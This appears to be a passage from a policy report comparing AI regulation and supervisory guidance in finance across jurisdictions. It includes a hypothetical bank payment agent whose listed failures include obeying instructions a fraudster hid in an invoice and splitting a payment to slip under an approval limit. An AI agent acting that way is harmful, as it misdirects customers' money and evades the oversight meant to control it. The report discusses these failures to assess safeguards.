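Even the right to an explanation has a partial precedent in the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Under the directive, a consumer can ask a lender to explain an automated credit assessment and have a person review it. The directive is a law for one sector, and it was due to apply a year before the AI Act's duties on credit scoring. It does not cover mortgages or life and health insurance.

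The extra duties also cost money, which a small lender may find harder to absorb than a large bank. In November 2025 the Parliament adopted a resolution stressing that rules for AI in finance should be proportionate and avoid unnecessary burdens, according to Bird & Bird. Lawmakers have since removed a little of the repetition by letting a lender refer to its data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, when it assesses the effect on fundamental rights.

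The case for the Act is stronger outside the large banks. A credit agency that doesn't lend still has to meet the requirements for its scores, and so does a software company that sells scoring systems to dozens of small lenders. If one of those systems is faulty, the authority can make the seller correct it for every lender that uses it. The public database should also let journalists and consumer groups see which systems are on the market, whereas a bank's inventory of models is normally confidential.

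Under the substance test, the Act does well on consequences and reach. A company that breaks the high-risk requirements faces fines up to the same maximum as a model developer, with lower limits for smaller companies. The Act does less well on measurement, because providers declare how accurate their systems are and the Act sets no minimum. A credit-scoring system gets no independent check before launch, although a supervisor can inspect it and its data later. The Act therefore seems likely to change little at a bank that already tests its models well, and more at the companies that sell models to banks.

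Borrowers may wait well beyond December 2027 to benefit from the Act. A scoring system that a lender puts into service before that date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Lenders therefore have a reason to launch planned models before then and to put off replacing old ones, even those that have become less accurate. The exemption should gradually matter less as lenders rebuild their scoring models, but the Act sets no date by which a private lender's old system must comply.

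## Whether sector rules converge faster than general AI laws

A general AI law, such as the EU's AI Act, is a statute that covers AI in more than one industry. Financial supervisors usually agree on guidance faster than legislatures pass such laws. But supervisors can issue guidance without a vote, and most of their speed advantage disappears when only binding rules are compared.

### General AI laws outside the EU

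Legislatures elsewhere have borrowed from the AI Act to very different degrees.

| Place | Progress by late 2026 | What it shares with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Passed 10 December 2025, in force since 1 March 2026 | Most of its concepts, including risk levels and separate duties for providers and deployers |
| Brazil | Approved by the Senate on 10 December 2024, still in the lower house | Banned practices, risk levels, human oversight |
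| South Korea | Passed 26 December 2024, in force since 22 January 2026 | Extra duties for sensitive uses, but no bans |
| Canada | Introduced June 2022, lapsed January 2025 | A focus on "high-impact" systems |
| Colorado | Signed May 2024, replaced May 2026, due to start 1 January 2027 | Duties for "high-risk" systems, since dropped |
| Japan | Passed 28 May 2025, mostly in force a week later | Very little |

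Vietnam copied the most from the EU's AI Act. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes many of the Vietnamese law's concepts as lifted from the Act. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the law a clear case of the Brussels effect, the tendency of EU rules to become the standard elsewhere. The National Assembly passed the bill only 13 days after receiving it on 27 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

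Legislators could probably move that fast because they left the hard questions for later. The prime minister decides which systems count as high-risk, and Baker McKenzie (2026) found many vague points that the government still had to clarify. Financial firms have until 1 September 2027 to make their existing AI systems comply. The Oxford researchers classed Vietnam's adoption of the Basel rules as mock compliance, so the date it passed an AI law is weak evidence of what it will enforce.

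South Korea adopted the EU's idea of a sensitive class of uses, but not its penalties. The Korean class includes credit evaluation and loan screening, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* puts the largest Korean fine at 30 million won, about $21,000, compared with as much as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover in the EU. The responsible ministry is putting off most investigations and fines for at least a year, according to International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, so an ordinary violation will go unpunished until at least 25 months after the law passed. In July 2026, the newspaper Edaily reported that companies were still unsure how to tell whether a system was high-impact.

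Japan passed a different kind of law, which mainly requires the government to promote AI. Companies' only direct duty is to "endeavor to cooperate" with the government, and White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* confirms that the law sets no penalties. Including Japan in a count of countries with general AI laws therefore means counting a law that companies could hardly break.

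Brazil's bill follows the AI Act closely. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act* finds similar bans and similar lists of high-risk sectors in the two texts. But the Brazilian senators added a chapter of rights for individuals and left credit scoring out of the highest risk class. Leaders of the lower house planned a vote for 27 May 2026 but missed the date. By October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

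Canada's bill died when the prime minister suspended Parliament. The Logic reports that the minister for AI has since promised not to reintroduce it. Miller Thomson, a law firm, found no plan for a comprehensive law in the national AI strategy of June 2026. Companies had worried that the bill might be stricter than the AI Act. A lawyer quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* argued that a country of Canada's size could not have the strictest law and still keep its AI companies. This is the usual fear about competition between governments, and it may have had some effect here.

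Canada also allows a comparison within one country. Parliament had the general AI bill for 31 months and did not pass it. The bank and insurance supervisor, OSFI, published its draft guideline on models 17 months after the bill was introduced and finished it 22 months later. OSFI had an easier task, since its guideline covers only the firms it supervises and is not law.

### Colorado replaced its Act before it started

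In May 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It would have required companies that built or used high-risk AI to manage its risks, assess its impact and take care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

Colorado legislators failed to rewrite the state's AI Act in 2025, and moved its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI then sued to stop it. A federal court barred enforcement on 27 April 2026 while the case continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The state's attorney general had joined xAI in asking for the pause (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

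Legislators introduced a replacement bill four days after the court order, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Only one senator and six representatives voted against it on third reading, according to the bill's page, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

Suppose a bank refuses a loan after its software gives the applicant a low score. Under Colorado's amended AI law, the bank must have told her in advance that software would play a part in the decision, and it must explain what that part was within 30 days of the refusal. She can have wrong data corrected and ask for a review by a person with the authority to change the decision, though the bank need only provide one if it is "commercially reasonable". The bank no longer has to assess beforehand whether its software might discriminate. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, adds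 that banks will have to show customers all the data the AI used to turn them down.

Colorado's general law also treats an insurer as complying, generally, if it is subject to the state's separate insurance law on algorithms and outside consumer data. But the state has never adopted the testing rule under the insurance law, so the general law relies on sector rules that lack their most important part.

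Enforcement will start gently. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The attorney general's department has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", according to Crenshaw's submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). Crenshaw wanted a binding delay of at least a year instead.

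The American guidance on model risk lasted 15 years and shaped how large banks worked, while Colorado's first Act lasted two years without applying to anyone, even though statutes are supposed to outlast guidance. A long gap between passing a law and applying it gives companies time to prepare, but it also gives opponents time to change the law. EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties on credit scoring during such a gap.

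### Three states and the frontier developers

State laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are the strongest evidence that legislatures can copy each other quickly. California's governor signed the first, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and publish how they manage the most serious risks.

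New York's legislature passed an early version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California acted, so New York did not simply copy California. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated changes that brought the text close to California's and signed it in December, but New York kept a stricter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. AI Law Tracker lists the act as starting on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks, and that a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

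Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, ten months after California, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The adoption of the insurance regulators' AI bulletin suggested that a text spreads further when it requires less, but Illinois made the law it copied stricter.

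The training-compute threshold in AI laws is good evidence of borrowing. California and New York both define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. South Korea uses the same threshold for its rules on large-scale systems, while the EU's is ten times lower. The 10²⁶ threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Lawmakers are unlikely to arrive at exactly 10²⁶ just by thinking about the risks, so the shared number is stronger evidence of borrowing than shared words such as "transparency". Like the rules on model risk, the threshold remained in use elsewhere after the American text it came from was no longer in effect.

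These laws were easy to copy partly because they apply to a handful of companies, most of which had already published safety policies. A developer that has written a framework for California can also publish nearly the same document for New York and Illinois, so complying with the second and third laws takes much less work than complying with the first, with audits the main exception.

Only three of the 50 states have such laws, but reaching half matters less for AI than for banks because a developer usually sells the same model in every state. People in Ohio may therefore benefit from an audit that Illinois requires. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known, and the other two laws have not taken effect.

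New York put its Department of Financial Services, which wrote the state's cyber rule, in charge of overseeing frontier AI developers. Almost no other financial supervisor has any authority over companies that build AI, and the department needed the legislature to grant its authority.

### Forty years of data protection law

General AI laws are too recent to show how far they will spread. Data protection laws, which restrict what organisations may do with personal information, have a much longer record. Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 89 countries with such a law in early 2012 and 109 at the start of 2015, so about 40 years after Sweden's law, roughly half of the world's countries had one.

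The EU helped data protection laws spread by restricting transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. A call centre in Buenos Aires that wanted European customers' records therefore had a reason to want an EU-style law in Argentina. The AI Act creates no such reason, because a Brazilian company that sells AI in the EU must follow the Act whether or not Brazil has a similar law, and it gains no easier access if Brazil passes one. The Act may therefore spread less widely than EU data protection law did.

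Brazil's experience also shows how long enforcement can take. In 2018 it passed a data protection law modelled on the EU's. Its data protection authority began work in 2020 but issued its first significant sanction only in 2023. Barbieri Advogados expects meaningful enforcement of an AI law might not begin until 2030 or later, even if Congress had passed the bill in 2026.

### The cases in one table

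The times below run from the first text. The first-enforcement column gives the earliest known case anywhere in the group.

| Rule and first text | Form | Comparison group | Half had adopted it after | Half had it in force after | First enforcement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about Mythos, 2026 | Guidance | 6 rich jurisdictions | 38 days | 38 days | None known |
| Insurance AI bulletin, 2023 | Guidance | 50 US states | Not reached in 29 months | Not reached | None known |
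| Model risk, 2011 | Guidance | G7 | 12 years | 13 years | 21 months |
| IOSCO memorandum, 2002 | Voluntary agreement | About 130 jurisdictions | Under 18 years | Under 18 years | Does not apply |
| Basel III core, 2010 | Binding rule | Basel Committee members | Under 6 years | Under 6 years | Not recorded |
| Basel I, 1988 | Binding rule | All countries | About 10 years | Not recorded | Not recorded |
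| Insurers' data security, 2017 | State law | 50 US states | 6 years or more | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Insider trading, 1934 | Mostly statute | 103 countries with a stock market | 58 years | Not recorded | 27 years |
| Data protection, 1973 | General statute | All countries | About 40 years | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| General AI laws, 2024 | General statute | G7 | 10 months | 11 months, for some provisions | None known |
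| Frontier developers, 2025 | State law | 50 US states | Not reached in 14 months | Not reached | None known |

The table leaves out threat-led security tests and supervisors' own AI principles, because nobody has counted how many members of a fixed group have adopted them.

Financial supervisors' texts took from 38 days to 12 years to reach half of a group, so being in the same sector can't explain much of the speed by itself. The speed probably depended more on how alarmed the supervisors were and how much work a text created for firms.

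### Guidance against guidance, statute against statute

The G7 result for general AI laws depends on how countries are counted. Half of the G7 had such a law within a year of the AI Act, whereas guidance on model risk took 12 years to reach half. But France, Germany and Italy all count because of a single EU law, and Japan, the fourth country, counts because of a law with no penalties. If the EU counts as one legislature, two out of five have acted. If Japan doesn't count, the G7 has not reached half.

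The comparison also depends on the starting date. Other governments could borrow from the AI Act proposal as soon as the European Commission published it in April 2021. Measured from then, the G7 took about four years, which is still faster than the model risk guidance but far slower than the supervisors' warnings in 2026.

The American states provide a fairer test, because the same 50 states could copy three different texts.

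| Text | Does adopting it take a legislature's vote? | States with it after 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance regulators' AI bulletin | No | 16 |
| Frontier developer law, including California's original | Yes | 3 |
| Insurance regulators' data security law | Yes | 1 |

The frontier laws, which are unrelated to financial supervision, spread at least as fast as the insurers' data security law. The numbers are small, but they suggest that avoiding a vote mattered more than belonging to one sector, although the bulletin may also have spread faster because it required less than the data security law.

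Nonbinding general texts can also spread quickly. When the OECD published its AI principles in May 2019, 42 countries adopted them the same day. The countries had negotiated the text beforehand, as the insurance supervisors had with their bulletin, so counting from publication day leaves out the time spent negotiating.

The answer changes if we count only binding rules. Supervisors' fastest convergence took about ten years for Basel I and under six for the core of Basel III, and many supervisors could write capital rules under powers they already had. Basel II was delayed where a parliament had to act first, as in Chile. Insider trading bans usually needed a statute, and they spread more slowly than data protection laws, although many of the countries had no stock exchange for much of that time.

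Sector rules therefore converge faster than general AI laws when they are guidance issued under existing powers. The same seems true of binding rules that a supervisor can write itself, at least in banking. But there is no good evidence that legislatures copy a statute faster because it covers only banks or insurers.

Supervisors' committees also have the advantage of regular meetings, though this is hard to separate from the advantage of their powers. Legislators from different countries have no comparable body that drafts laws for them. Jones and Zeitz's results for Basel II suggest that regular contact helps, but it is not enough on its own, because the model risk guidance spread slowly among supervisors who knew each other well.

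A country that relies on guidance can also drop its response to a new danger as quickly as it adopted it, as the United States showed when it withdrew the model risk guidance.

### Medicine and telecoms

Brazil is a test of whether the pattern holds outside finance, because several of its regulators acted while the general AI bill was stalled. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) describes three of these regulators.

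| Regulator | Date | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | April 2025 | Made eight AI principles binding on operators, including fairness and explainability |
| Medicine | February 2026 | Required doctors to keep the final say and barred AI from giving patients a diagnosis directly |
| Securities | July 2026 | Set up a division whose tasks include AI guidelines |

All three regulators acted before Congress did, and two of them issued binding rules. Those rules differ greatly in how much they require. A hospital can tell whether its software is sending diagnoses to patients, but it is hard to know when a telephone company has broken a principle of "pluralism". The securities regulator has so far only reorganised itself. TozziniFreire sees this as a sign that AI governance is a priority there, but brokers have no new duties yet.

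Medical device regulators also work much like bank supervisors. In October 2021 the American, Canadian and British regulators jointly published ten principles for good machine learning practice. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, their equivalent of the Basel Committee, issued its own ten principles in January 2025. The AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices, start only in August 2028.

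The device principles are not binding either, but regulators can require approval before many higher-risk devices are sold, a power bank supervisors rarely have over AI. A manufacturer that hasn't tested its software on patients like those who will use it may have trouble getting approval, even though no law mentions the ten principles.

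## Whether the copied AI guidance makes finance safer

Financial supervisors agreed on AI guidance quickly, but nobody has measured whether it prevents harm. The firmest of the recent texts, from Singapore's MAS, doesn't take effect until October 2027. For now, the best evidence comes from what the texts call for, how similar controls have worked elsewhere, and what bank examiners have achieved with older risks. This evidence suggests the guidance can help where an examiner follows it up, but does little about dangers that begin at the companies that build the models.

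### Four texts side by side

The table compares MAS's guidelines, the FSB's practices, IOSCO's toolkit and the OCC's framework for examiners.

| | MAS | FSB | IOSCO | OCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers how firms govern AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers AI from outside suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers AI agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mainly for examiners to use | No | No | Yes | Yes |
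| Supervisor expects firms to follow it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sets a numerical limit on errors or harm | No | No | No | No |
| Requires a test by someone outside the firm | No | No | No | No |
| Requires firms to report AI incidents | No | No | No | No |
| Gives the supervisor a new power to halt a system | No | No | No | No |

All four do badly on the first part of the substance test, a measurable outcome. IOSCO's toolkit includes indicators, but its tools are "non-binding, non-prescriptive", according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The OCC's framework mentions metrics and thresholds, but a bank may set these itself.

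The texts differ more on outside checks and consequences. MAS and the OCC both have examiners. MAS can mark a firm down for ignoring its guidelines, but OCC examiners would have to show that a bank had broken a law or acted unsafely. The FSB does not examine firms. IOSCO designed its toolkit to complement national frameworks, according to A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), so its effect depends on the national supervisors that use it. On the last part of the test, none of the four texts applies to the developer of a rented model.

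Some of these gaps matter less than others. Many supervisors can already order a bank to stop an unsafe activity, and firms in many countries must report serious technology failures under other rules. Numerical limits are hard to set for some uses of AI. *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* (Nassr and Mueller, 2026) says that some struggle to determine a fair threshold between groups of customers. A limit is easier to set for payments, because the right person either received the right amount or did not.

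### An agent that can start payments

Suppose a bank offers its business customers an AI agent that reads and pays their invoices. The bank rents the underlying model from a developer. The agent makes 2,000 payments a day, and an employee must approve any payment over $10,000.

If the bank followed the FSB's practices, it would record what the agent is for, what it must not do, which model it uses, who is responsible for it and how it performed in tests. Some banks also list the tools each agent can access and certify the agent for a defined range of work. Under the OCC's framework, the bank could also record who may start the agent and when a person must suspend it. MAS's draft also called for a risk assessment covering the agent's impact, its complexity and how much the bank relies on it, according to Fintech News Singapore.

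The bank's own staff could do all the testing. The FSB wants testers to be independent of the developers, and MAS's draft called for independent validation of high-risk AI, but the testers, validators and developers can all work for the same bank. The FSB suggests that testers try to talk the agent into exceeding its limits. In one of its examples, a firm bars a new agent from all financial transactions until the firm has done more of this testing. An equally cautious bank might not have launched the payment agent yet.

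An examiner could ask for the agent's inventory entry, test results and payment log, and could ask to see someone switch the agent off. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a standing topic in routine examinations. Their examiners were asking about emergency shutdowns, human review and who may step in when a system fails. The agencies were mainly collecting facts and had not required any particular practice.

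A bank could answer all these questions well and still miss some failures.

| What the agent does | Would the bank notice? |
|---|---|
| Tries to pay $40,000 on its own | Yes, because the limit blocks the payment |
| Pays an $8,000 invoice twice | Yes, if the bank checks for duplicates |
| Splits a $40,000 invoice into five payments of $8,000 | Not if the limit looks at one payment at a time |
| Obeys instructions that a fraudster hid in an invoice | Only if something else checks the payee's account |
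| Makes more mistakes after the developer updates the model | Perhaps not for weeks |

For the last failure, suppose the update raises the share of wrong payments from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The agent now makes about two wrong payments a day. The FSB describes firms that monitor agents by checking a sample of their work. If employees check 20 random payments a day, they have about a one-in-three chance of finding a wrong payment within 20 working days. By then the agent has made about 40. Customers may complain sooner, which helps if the bank connects the complaints to the agent.

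Five banks that rent the same model might each record a few odd payments, none serious enough to report. No supervisor would see the pattern, just as none saw the one in German banks' default estimates until researchers pooled the loans. The FSB encourages firms to share information about AI incidents and near misses, but sharing is voluntary. Of the four missing requirements, compulsory incident reporting would probably help most here, provided it covered small failures too.

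Singapore's automatic checkpoints for agents could catch the split invoice if they added up everything the agent pays one supplier in a week. But the framework behind them, SAFR, is still a potential approach, according to Fintech News Singapore, and is separate from the expectations in MAS's guidelines.

Customers can also use their own AI agents, which banks don't have in their inventories. When one of these agents logs in, the bank may see only an ordinary login. In November, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers not to give AI agents the login details for their financial accounts, according to AsiaOne's *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026). He thought there were too few safeguards to ensure that the agents acted safely and followed instructions.

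### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Human oversight may be the most widely copied control in AI guidance. MAS, the FSB, the OCC, the international insurance supervisors and EU lawmakers all included some form of it. Often this means a human in the loop who approves each decision.

Officials have started to doubt that keeping a human in the loop works. According to Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested in May that it was more important to keep someone accountable overall. Nassr and Mueller report that many people find it hard to explain how a human in the loop should work in practice. The FSB lists the assumption that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" as a common misconception, and considers it impractical for people to watch AI agents' decisions in real time as the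 use of agents grows.

Research on how people work with automated advice supports these doubts. In a 2023 study led by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system and could ignore. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

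As an AI system improves, its mistakes become rarer, and people are bad at spotting rare things. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Trained bank staff may do better than volunteers, but an employee who reviews the payment agent's work would be looking for mistakes much rarer than one in 100.

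People do sometimes catch the machine's errors. The computer scientist Maria De-Arteaga and two co-authors studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family, which probably helped. An employee who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice has much less information to check it against.

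A trading error at Citigroup shows how little an approval screen may achieve, although the mistake was human and the algorithm involved was not advanced AI. In May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order worth $444 billion. A fixed limit in the bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it. The trader also got a pop-up with hundreds of warnings but could dismiss it without scrolling down to read them all. A trading algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The fixed limit worked much better than the warnings. British supervisors fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

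*Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026) reports that Menon, who used to run MAS, also wanted banks and wealth managers to limit AI agents' autonomy over clients' money. He asked why an agent should have looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager. The FSB's suggestions for agents include requiring two people to approve transactions above a certain amount and giving agents no direct access to payment systems. A hard limit doesn't depend on anyone staying alert, though someone still has to set it sensibly.

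A bank that relies on human reviewers could measure how well they do. The FSB suggests investigating reviewers who approve everything without changes, and rewarding good decisions. A bank could also slip fake bad payments into the queue, as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans. If reviewers stopped 62 of 100 fakes, the bank and its examiner would know roughly how much protection the reviewers provide. None of the four texts sets a minimum share of bad payments that reviewers must stop.

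The FSB also lists "kill switches", which let a person stop a system. Since 2018, EU trading rules have required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have one that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The payment agent could have a similar switch, but it would help only after somebody noticed a problem, and it wouldn't recover money already sent.

### Oversight of technology suppliers

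The EU and Britain have given their authorities some power over technology suppliers that many financial firms depend on. These suppliers could in principle include the laboratories that build AI models.

Under the EU's DORA law, the authorities for banking, insurance and securities designate suppliers as critical based partly on how many important firms use them and how hard they would be to replace. One authority then takes the lead on each supplier and can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, the authority can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. It can't fine the supplier for rejecting a recommendation, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, make firms stop using the service.

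The EU authorities published their first list of 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, on 18 November 2025. Some of these companies or their affiliates also build AI models, but the list included no company whose main business is building them, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. When a bank rents Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud, the authorities can ask Amazon how it keeps the service running and secure, but they have no general oversight of how Anthropic trains or tests its models.

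In Britain, the Treasury chooses the critical suppliers, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (its banking supervision arm) and the FCA oversee them. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025. Designated suppliers must test their resilience and report serious incidents, and the supervisors can restrict or ban their services to financial firms. In January 2026 a House of Commons committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers, and urged it to designate the main AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year. Neither the British nor the EU regime is known to cover a specialist AI developer yet.

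American bank supervisors have had the power since the 1960s to examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks. They are not known to have used it to examine an AI laboratory.

Designating a laboratory would help with some risks more than others. The European and British regimes are mainly meant to keep services running and secure. Supervisors could use them to check whether a developer can survive the loss of a data centre, or whether it warns banks before it changes a model. The regimes are much less useful for judging whether the model might deceive its users or help criminals. The authorities that oversee developers' safety work, such as the European Commission's AI Office, got that job from legislatures.

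The FSB mentions direct oversight of critical suppliers only in a footnote. Its main advice is that when a developer won't answer questions, the bank should test the model more, use it only for low-risk work, or not use it at all.

### The same model at many banks

An AI model that is safe enough for one bank can be dangerous when many banks share it. Suppose ten banks each use an AI system that fails on one day in 100. If the systems are independent, two or more banks fail together on about one day in 230, and all ten almost never do. If all ten rent the same model and it fails for everyone at once, all ten fail together on one day in 100. Each bank's failure rate is the same in both cases, so an examiner who visits one bank at a time can't tell which case applies.

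Concentration among model suppliers was already noticeable in 2024. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, three suppliers received 44% of British firms' mentions of outside model providers. The figure doesn't measure how much firms use the models, so it is only a rough guide to dependence.

Renting different models may help less than it seems to. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Exam questions are very different from payments or trading, but the result suggests that a second model would not be a fully independent check on the first.

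The FSB recognises that common models could lead firms to act alike and make a market panic worse. In its practices, however, it mostly leaves individual firms to manage concentration by recording their suppliers and planning how to replace them. If eight of the ten banks name the same backup supplier, it may not have the capacity to take them all at once, and their plans could fail together. The FSB also suggests joint exercises with AI suppliers, which could reveal this shared dependence, but a bank on its own has little reason to organise one.

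### What the paperwork makes possible

DORA is one of the best arguments for lists. Every financial firm it covers must keep a register of its technology contracts and report the details to its supervisor. A register doesn't prevent failures by itself, but the EU authorities needed these registers to identify the 19 suppliers they designated for oversight.

AI inventories could serve the same purpose. A supervisor who collected them from every bank could count how many banks used the same model for payments. Nassr and Mueller note that limited data on financial firms' use of AI makes the resulting vulnerabilities hard to monitor.

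An inventory is less useful if its categories are too broad. Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives the example of the early 2000s, when investors and regulators treated everything with an AAA credit rating as similarly safe, including complicated bundles of mortgage debt. A bank could make the same mistake by listing both the payment agent and an email-drafting tool as "productivity assistants".

Naming a responsible manager can also have consequences for that manager. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the system's supplier was ready. Without a clearly responsible person, the supervisor might have been able to punish only the bank, which was fined separately. Managers who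 remember the case have a personal reason to ask whether a new AI supplier's assurances are true.

Optional guidance can also become binding. Tests that simulate cyberattacks on banks began as voluntary schemes in several European countries and became a legal requirement under DORA. The financial industry evidently thinks this could happen with AI guidance, since GFMA (2026) asked the FSB to make sure that its practices and case studies did not become prescriptive rules. But supervisors can relax their expectations too, as American supervisors did when they withdrew the 2011 guidance on model risk.

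### Do examinations change what banks do?

There is good evidence that examining banks makes them safer, though the evidence is about lending, not AI. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more attention from supervisors. Beverly Hirtle and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared these banks with banks of similar size that were not among the largest in their own districts. The closely watched banks had less risky loans and more stable results, and were no less profitable.

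John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied a sudden weakening of supervision. In 1983 the office that supervised savings banks in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff left, and examinations became less frequent. Savings banks in those states then took more risk than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. The move was not a response to the savings banks' condition, so this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between strict and lenient supervisors.

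Researchers led by Diana Bonfim found that banks in Portugal became much less likely to keep lending to failing companies after inspectors visited and went through the banks' loans. An examiner with an AI questionnaire, by contrast, might look only at a bank's AI policy.

The closest evidence on technology is an official's opinion. In a 2024 speech, the head of the OCC partly credited years of supervisory pressure for banks' relative resilience when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world (OCC, 2024). He may be right, but he was judging his own agency's work. He also said that a third of the large banks the OCC supervised had a poor rating for their technology. Examiners were evidently willing to find fault with large banks, but had not yet got them to fix everything.

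Examiners would need enough time and skill to do the same for AI. Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warns that large banks are growing far faster than the teams that supervise them, while technological change is accelerating. An examiner who can read a loan file may not know how to test a payment agent. If supervisors copy the questions but don't hire people who can judge the answers, we can't infer much about what will happen with AI from the evidence on lending.

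### Enforcement so far

No supervisor is known to have punished a firm for ignoring any of the four texts, and for now none really could, because MAS's guidelines are not yet in effect and the other three create no obligations. The cases involving AI or similar automation rest on older laws.

| Year | Authority | Firm | What went wrong | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Hello Digit | A savings algorithm caused overdrafts | $2.7 million |
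| 2024 | SEC | Delphia and Global Predictions | False claims about using AI | $400,000 in total |
| 2025 | SEC | Two Sigma | The firm was slow to fix known weaknesses in its investment models | $90 million |

The Two Sigma case is a good argument for keeping records. The investment firm's staff had identified weaknesses by 2019, but the firm did not fix them until 2023. Before then, an employee changed several models without permission, which cost some clients money. Evidence that the firm had known about the weaknesses made its inaction much harder to defend. An AI inventory with a column for unresolved faults could give an examiner the same kind of evidence before anyone lost money.

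Hello Digit is the case closest to the payment agent. Its app decided when to move money from customers' current accounts into savings, and the company promised that the transfers would never overdraw an account. The app overdrew accounts often enough that customers complained almost daily. The company had also promised to repay any overdraft charges, but often refused. The bureau used a general law against deceiving consumers, and needed to show only what the company had promised and what happened to its customers, not how the algorithm worked.
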